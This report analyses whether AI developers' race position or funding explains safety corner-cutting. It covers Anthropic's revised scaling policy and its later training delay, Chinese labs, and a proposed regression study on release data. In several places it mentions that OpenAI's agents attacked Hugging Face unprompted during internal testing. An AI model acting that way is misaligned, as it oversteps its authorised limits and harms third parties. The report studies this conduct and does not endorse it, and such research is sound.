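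Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It addresses concerns such as data leaks and false statements, so a model could do well on it without being tested on whether it would help with weapons. In November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If the law requires testing before release, all four developers will have to do it, regardless of who funds them or how far behind they are.

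American export controls have also left Chinese developers short of advanced chips. DW reports that this led them to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology, so they may give weights away more because of the shortage than because they are behind. A developer with too few chips also has less computing power to spare for safety, so monitoring on the scale that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 would be a much bigger sacrifice for Moonshot. The shortage could get worse, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation may push the lag to as much as nine months.

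The four developers' funding may be more alike than their ownership suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and state capital. If the committee is even partly right, a hedge fund's lab, a conglomerate's division and two start-ups share a powerful backer, and their similar conduct would also fit the funding explanation.

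## Anthropic: a loosened pledge, then a delay

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development if it could not make its models safe enough, yet in November it delayed training its next model to make time for more safety work. The company had the same chief executive and no parent company at either date, so a change of owner can't explain the difference. Claim (b) could explain it if Anthropic had little or no lead in February and a comfortable one by November.

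### The old promise

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, before any other company had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In the last version before it loosened its pledge, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it had publicly promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed better security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was adequate.

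A footnote contained an exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on the same reasoning. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and that Anthropic broadened the exception the following year. So Anthropic's promise depended on what its rivals did well before February 2026, although many readers thought it was unconditional.

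### How rivals enter the new test

In the new version of 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it now only recommends security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a state. Its promises to delay depend on its competitors:

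- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **All competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.
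- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a high bar. It means roughly that a model could fit two years of recent AI progress into one.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if it is level with a careless rival, the situation in claim (b). According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still included the appendix on competitors.

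### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The same danger appears in Polborn's model. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen and said it wanted to prepare for it.

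In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies could help, but stronger models were available by the time researchers finished one. One company might also be unable to build some future safeguards alone. A developer with a two-year lead would have had the same problems, so race pressure was probably only part of the reason for the change.

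Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it talked so much about safety. He thought the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and might give other companies an excuse to loosen their own rules. They also thought a company worried about collective action should be lobbying harder for regulation.

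They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting this would have triggered expensive safeguards. They argue that being open about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would break. That is a reasonable defence, but the old promise would at least have made it embarrassing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

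The revision is a mild case of corner-cutting at most. Anthropic loosened its rules, which allows it to do less in future, but it kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

Anthropic was also willing to lose business at about the same time. It refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then stopped using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. A company that cared only about keeping up with its rivals would probably have allowed the uses Anthropic refused.

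### The call to slow down and the delay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises the two developments that had changed Amodei's mind: AI systems across the industry were now helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

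Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. According to the headline of NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), OpenAI would also delay its stock-market listing. A chief executive can easily agree with an essay without acting on it, so these statements are weak evidence that either company would slow down. OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence.

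Amodei announced more concrete steps on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes them as first steps towards rules he wants Congress to pass:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
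- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into better capabilities.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, for example, it would be giving up half its lead.

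The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days, based on a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not the research that makes each run more productive.

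The 14-day wait could matter more. The group estimates that if developers kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only for itself and only as an experiment.

### Whether its lead had grown

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
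|---|---|---|
| Decision | Dropped its general promise to pause | Delayed training and paused releases |
| Race position | Near the front, with no clear lead | About level with Google and OpenAI in late October |
| Money | Private investors and customers | Newly listed, with about $79 billion in new money |
| Rivals' conduct | Anthropic expected some to carry on without strong safeguards | OpenAI had paused some work and scrapped a model |
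| Perceived danger | Ambiguous test results | An actual attack by a rival's agents |

Anthropic was one of several developers near the front in February. Google's Gemini 3 had alarmed OpenAI three months earlier, and Anthropic did not claim a significant lead when it published the new policy. Its position then improved. In July Musk called it the obvious leader, and in September Karpf, a critic of the company, wrote that it was winning the race.

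That lead seems to have disappeared by the time of the delay. By late October, Google had moved a point ahead of Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index, with OpenAI just behind both. Anthropic may have had a much stronger unreleased model, but so may its rivals. Amodei's remark that the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart also suggests he did not think Anthropic was safely ahead.

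These events therefore fit claim (b) only partly. In February, Anthropic committed in its policy to delay a dangerous model only while it had a significant lead, which is unusually direct evidence that its managers reason as claim (b) assumes. In November, it delayed a model without such a lead, apparently doing more than its policy required. Its behaviour only partly resembles the theoretical model in which a leader pauses while a follower races, because the leader in that model starts out ahead.

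Supporters of claim (b) could reply that the delay doesn't count because, if Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gave up very little progress towards the most powerful systems. But the pause in general releases is harder to dismiss, since customers can't pay to use a model before it is released to them.

Amodei also weakened one of the arguments for the February change. He now says a company that isn't in the lead can still push others towards better safety practices, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race for first place, since racing also makes its rivals go faster. If he is right, Anthropic had less to fear from falling behind than it argued in February.

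### Money, danger and what rivals were doing

Anthropic's finances had changed a lot by November. It sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which would raise about $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders also sold some. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic had signed leases and other deals for computing power and infrastructure that will cost it $900 billion, including $70 billion due within 12 months. The new shares alone could therefore cover about the first year of those commitments.

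The optimistic funding explanation fits the six-week delay well, because a company with that much cash can afford to wait. But a shortage of money is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to loosen its policy in February, because the company already had plenty of cash before the listing and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The pessimistic version fits less well, because Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, when one might have expected new shareholders to want faster releases.

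Anthropic's leaders may also have hoped to influence the law. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, and Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. An industry-wide slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. But a delay by Anthropic alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and Musk supported the call to slow down even though his company was behind.

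The delay is better explained by fear of what the models could do. That fear also explains why OpenAI, which held a different position in the race, slowed down after the same attack. But Anthropic's managers already believed in February that dangerous capabilities were close, and they responded by loosening the policy. If fear caused the delay, seeing agents attack another company must have affected them more than ambiguous test results did.

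Rivals' conduct probably mattered too, as it did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. In February, Anthropic argued that stopping would be pointless if others carried on. By November, OpenAI had paused some of its work, scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and publicly supported a slower pace, which weakened that argument. Two decisions by one company aren't enough to separate the effect of rivals' conduct from that of fear of an accident, especially since the attack on Hugging Face caused much of OpenAI's restraint.

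### The White House accord and common rules

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

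Outside audits could still reduce corner-cutting. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with full access could at least tell the public which safeguards the company had put in place. But the accord does not address the time a careful developer loses to its rivals.

In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, while letting them otherwise race, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A common limit on research into new capabilities would cut it to about 4%. That limit would also lengthen the time between AI automating programming and surpassing human scientists from 18 months to 69. These figures depend on invented inputs, but the reasoning behind them is simply that no lab loses its place if all of them slow down together.

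In Gan's model, labs would also slow down if each one published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Real labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use anything the labs published.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both delays are shorter than the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at up to 6 to 12 months in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). An American law might therefore relieve much of the competitive pressure among American companies without letting Chinese developers overtake them.

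Lifland thinks that making the most powerful systems safe will require slower progress for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, no American law is enough without an agreement with China. Amodei also wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, and he welcomed a White House plan for a hotline to report incidents. But Trump rejected calls for such cooperation within days of the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Without an agreement, American developers would face more pressure from Chinese rivals the longer they waited.

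## How the two explanations could be tested with data

Anthropic's finances, its rivals' conduct and the apparent danger all changed between its loosened pledge and its delay, so its history alone isn't enough to separate their effects. Data on many releases by many developers could help separate them, because in any given quarter some developers are falling behind while others are catching up.

### What to count as a release

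The natural unit for such a study is one model release, since a developer has to decide before each release how much testing is enough. Models often reach users in stages, so the study needs a rule for choosing the release date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when it became available online, when its weights were published, and when a particular kind of user could run it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening online access, while OpenAI published GPT-2's largest weights 264 days after announcing that model. For a study of corner-cutting, the best date is probably the first day the general public can use the model, so that a developer gains nothing by calling a release "experimental".

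A list of releases leaves out what developers do with models before the public sees them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that pre-deployment testing does not catch a model that misbehaves during training or inside the company. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports two researchers' warning that developers have often not put internal safeguards in place. A dataset of releases could miss the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it happened during an internal test. A second dataset, with one row per developer per quarter, could cover internal incidents and changes to the rules.

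### Position before the decision

A researcher should measure race position before the developer decides to release, for example 60 days before launch. A developer that skips tests can release sooner, so it may rank higher after launch partly because it cut corners. The date of measurement can also change which claim a case supports. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved Google from behind to first. Its late model card therefore supports claim (a), about laggards, if the study uses Google's position before the release, and claim (b), about leaders with a small lead, if it uses the position afterward.

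Three measures are useful:

- **Rank** is simple, but it treats a gap of a week and a gap of a year alike.
- **Months behind** is the time since a rival first matched the developer's current best score. If a developer's best model scores 150 on 1 August and a rival reached 150 on 1 March, the developer is five months behind.
- **Lead** is the leader's distance from the next developer. Nobody knows yet how many months the rival will need to catch up, so the researcher has to take the gap in points and convert it using the recent rate of progress.

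### Weaknesses of the rankings

Developers can game rankings, as the private Arena tests before Llama 4 showed. If laggards do this more than leaders, they will appear closer to the front than they are. The benchmarks can also be poor. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI graded one newly reviewed benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

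Different indices also give different results. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, in which its Mythos Preview model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the same model on the ordinary trend of Epoch's version. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch's gives more weight to advanced mathematics. A study should therefore repeat its analysis with at least two indices and report all the results.

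Race positions can change within weeks. In late October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that by 11 November Anthropic had set a record of 174 with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic announced its training delay 19 days later. A researcher who used the October ranking would conclude that Anthropic had no lead to protect, but the November record suggests that it may briefly have had one.

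The hardest problem is that managers know about models the public has never seen. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimates that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones, on average, between late February and late September 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives growth rates on Anthropic's index of 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 afterwards. At those rates, 5 points is roughly two to four months of progress, which could be as large as the lead the study is trying to measure.

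Random errors in measuring position also make its effect look smaller than it is. If half the measured variation in months behind is error, a simple regression will find only about half the true effect. A result near zero would therefore be weak evidence against the position explanation.

### Measuring corner-cutting

The number of days between a model's release and the publication of its model card is easy to collect, but it measures transparency more than testing. A developer can score well by publishing a few uninformative pages on launch day, so the researcher should at least record separately whether the card contains test results.

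Whether outsiders tested the model before release is a more relevant measure, but a yes-or-no answer hides how much they did. METR's evaluations of two Anthropic models would both count as "yes". METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a "minimal set of tasks", 38 of its hardest software problems, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, interviewed an employee and had access to the model for 10 business days.

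A third measure is the number of tests that a developer promised or used to run but left out. The researcher has to decide what counts as a promise, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) observes that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. The results may also depend on which promises the researcher includes. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies kept their voluntary commitments best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Two people who haven't seen the position data should code each release separately, so that neither can decide doubtful cases to fit a preferred theory.

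The researcher can also record when developers loosen their rules, although some cases are hard to classify. xAI's draft framework contained capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds. It is debatable whether removing a threshold from a draft loosens a rule. Large developers also have a legal reason to delete precise promises, whatever their position in the race, because California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

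The number of days a developer spends on safety testing would be the best measure of corner-cutting. Hurried developers cut corners to save time, and a count of days would show even small changes. The researcher would need to compare tests of the same kind, because automation can shorten a test without making it worse.

Developers seldom publish when each safety test began and ended. Newspapers sometimes obtain this information from employees, but mainly when someone is already unhappy. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects what system cards disclose about several OpenAI models. For GPT-4o, outside experts had access from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, but OpenAI's hurried tests for catastrophic risks took a week. Both figures could be right, since they describe different work, but someone compiling a dataset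 carelessly could record either as the model's overall testing time.

The number of days spent testing a model is a better measure of a developer's care about safety than the number of days between finishing the model and releasing it, because a long wait isn't always a sign of care. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models can leave society less able to understand and react to AI.

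### Why published safety ratings are a poor substitute

Published ratings would save the researcher a lot of work, but they mostly score what companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria and gave scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). They chose to assess only the frameworks, and they acknowledge that a company might do more or less than its framework says. They scored Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

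The Future of Life Institute looks at more than frameworks, but it relies partly on companies' own survey answers, such as those in *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025). Its grades also cover matters unrelated to haste. For example, Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the 2026 reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

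Ratings also change too slowly to show the effect of race position, since a developer can fall behind and catch up between two editions. Meta's grade barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although its safety reporting improved greatly.

An alternative that doesn't depend on disclosure has been available since 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index measures the finished model, so a developer that skipped half its safety tests could still score well. Artificial Analysis also runs open-weight models without safety filters but tests closed models through their developers' own services, much as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Many open-weight developers are behind in the race, so a simple comparison of scores could overstate how much being behind harms safety.

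### The regression

With one row per release, a simple version of the test is

C(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + β × Behind(i,t) + λ × Lead(i,t) + δ × X(i,t) + ε(i,t)

for a release by developer i in quarter t.

- **C** is the measure of corner-cutting, such as days from release to model card.
- **α(i)**, the developer effect, is the developer's usual level. It allows for the possibility that one company is always slower to publish than another.
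- **γ(t)**, the date effect, covers anything that affects every developer in the same quarter, such as a change in the political mood.
- **Behind** is the number of months behind the best rival, or zero for the leader. Claim (a) predicts that β is positive.
- **Lead** is the leader's lead in months, or zero for everyone else. Claim (b) predicts that λ is negative, because a bigger lead should mean less corner-cutting.
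- **X** stands for other differences between releases, such as whether the model is a new flagship, whether a safety law applies to the developer, and how careful its closest rival has just been. δ is their effect.
- **ε** is everything the other terms leave unexplained.

Behind and Lead have separate slopes, as in studies of firms above and below their targets. But a straight line for laggards would miss those so far behind that they stop taking risks, so the researcher should also compare laggards in bands, such as less than three months behind, three to nine months, and more than nine.

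Because the regression includes date effects, it can test whether a developer's position in the race matters, but it can't test whether racing itself does. If a closer race made every developer cut corners at once, including those whose position hadn't changed, γ(t) would absorb that change, and β might be zero even though the race was doing great damage.

### Why funding is harder to test

Suppose the researcher adds a funding term, equal to 1 for a conglomerate division and 0 for an independent lab. The developer effects make the regression compare each developer with its own average. If Google were 6, 0 and 3 months behind at three releases (invented figures), its average would be 3 and the differences would be +3, −3 and 0. The regression could use those differences to estimate the effect of race position. Google's funding term would be 1 at all three releases, so every difference would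 be zero. The regression could not separate any influence of Alphabet's money on Google's usual conduct from the rest of Google's developer effect.

A model that includes developer effects can estimate the effect of funding type only from developers whose funding type changed. In this report that is mainly xAI, where the same man was in charge before and after the change. A model without developer effects could compare all divisions with all independent labs, but its estimate would also include every other difference between, for example, Meta and OpenAI.

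Multiplying Behind by the funding term still lets the researcher test whether funding changes how a developer responds to falling behind. The product varies from release to release even when the owner stays the same. The performance-feedback model of risk predicts that rich developers take more risk than poor ones when they fall behind, while the optimistic funding explanation predicts that they stay more patient. The estimate would be very rough, though, because there are so few developers of each type.

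### Rivals' surprise releases

A developer's race position depends partly on its own decisions, so even a good regression could confuse cause and effect. A rival's surprise release would help, because it changes the developer's position independently of those decisions. A researcher could compare models that a developer launched shortly before the release with those it launched shortly after. Developers that the release did not push further behind would serve as a comparison group.

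Financial economists already use releases in this way. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 releases from five leading developers and 36 from others, in windows as short as two or three days. But investors can react in minutes, while a developer may need weeks to change its testing plans, and by then another rival has often released something. For the models in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the median wait from a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 to the next release was 10.3 days. Only a few releases, perhaps ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, are surprising and important enough to stand out.

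A surprise can also affect a developer's conduct in ways other than changing its position in the race. ChatGPT put Google behind, but it may also have persuaded Google's managers that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. A researcher would see the combined effect and might wrongly attribute all of it to position.

### How little 72 releases could show

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Eight developers each make three comparable releases a year for three years, which gives 72 releases. After the regression removes developer and date effects, the number of months a developer is behind has a standard deviation of 2. Factors unrelated to race position cause the delay before a model card appears to vary, with a standard deviation of 15 days.

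Suppose the regression finds that each extra month behind adds 1 day of delay. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate, is about

15 / (2 × √72) ≈ 0.9 days

The 95% range, about two standard errors each way, runs from −0.8 to 2.8 days for each month behind. A developer six months behind might therefore publish its card anywhere from 5 days earlier to 17 days later than one level with the leader. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1 day, the study would need about 440 releases, which would take 18 years. It could detect a much bigger effect without the extra releases. If each month behind added 5 days, the range would be 3.2 to 6.8 days, which excludes zero.

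Claim (b) is harder to test because only one developer leads at a time. If 12 of the 72 releases came from the current leader, and the lead had a standard deviation of 1 month, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 4.3 days per month of lead.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because releases by the same developer tend to be similar, so 72 of them carry less information than 72 unrelated releases. Fernández Domingos and Han had the same problem with repeated decisions and corrected for it by grouping the decisions by pair of players, which gave them 172 groups. A study of AI developers would have only eight groups, too few for the usual correction to be reliable.

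### The cases so far

The table codes this report's AI cases roughly as the study would need. Gaps in points come from Epoch's index unless the table names another.

| Case | Position | Gap | Funding | What the developer cut | Best explanation other than position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Bard (March 2023) | Behind in products | Unclear in capability | Parent | Overruled its reviewers | Ethics reviews already weak |
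| OpenAI, GPT-4o (May 2024) | Near the front | Small | Investors, customers | Time for tests | Habit of rushing to meet launch dates |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Behind before launch, first after | 6 points behind, then 3 ahead | Parent | Prompt model card | Less fear of regulators |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | Behind | Over two months | Parent | Disclosure of test results | Undemanding framework |
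| OpenAI, o3 (April 2025) | Just overtaken | 3 points | Investors, customers | Time for some testers | Automated tests |
| xAI, Grok 4 (July 2025) | Perhaps behind before launch, near the top after | Unclear | Independent | Prompt model card | Inexperience |
| Anthropic, new policy (February 2026) | Near the front | No clear lead | Investors, customers | General promise to pause | Ambiguous test results |
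| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Behind | Unclear | Parent | Prompt full report, though it disclosed more | New laws (for the improvement) |
| OpenAI, internal tests (mid-2026) | Near the front | Small | Investors, customers | Monitoring | Pressure from investors |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | Behind | About 6 points (Artificial Analysis) | SpaceX, listed | Alignment audit | New shareholders and customers |
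| Chinese developers (2026) | Behind | About 1 to 8 months | Mixed | Few promises to break | Shared laws, scarce chips |
| OpenAI, pause (August 2026) | Near the front | Small | Investors, customers | Nothing clear | Its own rules, after an attack |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Behind before launch, about level after | Unclear | Parent | Nothing clear | Laws, greater danger |
| Anthropic, delay (November 2026) | Level or slightly ahead | Small | Newly listed | Nothing clear | Fear after the same attack |

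These rows are unsuitable for the regression. Most were included because they were notorious, and the few examples of restraint also made headlines. The table leaves out dozens of releases in which a developer ran its usual tests, published its card and attracted no attention.

Counting only well-known cases can produce a misleading pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that laggards make 100 releases and leaders make 20, and that each group cuts corners in 10% of them. Laggards would account for 10 of the 12 lapses. Someone who saw only the lapses might conclude that being behind causes corner-cutting, even though position had no effect. Reporters also have better sources at some companies than at others, so OpenAI's hurried tests may be better known than equally hurried tests elsewhere.

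A fair study would include every release above a chosen level of capability and code each one by the same rules. Better still, the researcher could publish the rules now and apply them to releases from 2027 onwards, before anyone knows which will become scandals.

### Data that already exist

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested race position against funding in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory regression is the closest in form.

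Researchers have already assembled much of the data on race position. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses Epoch AI's archive of release dates and scores for eight leading developers on 24 benchmarks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) matches releases to their Arena scores. Those scores date from August 2025, however, and a study of corner-cutting would need scores from before each launch.

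Data on conduct are much scarcer. In a few weeks, a researcher could collect publication dates and mentions of outside testers from model cards, but complete data on testing times would have to come from the developers or their testers. Even testers with unusual access may be unable to publish what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The start and end dates of safety tests would reveal much less to those developers.
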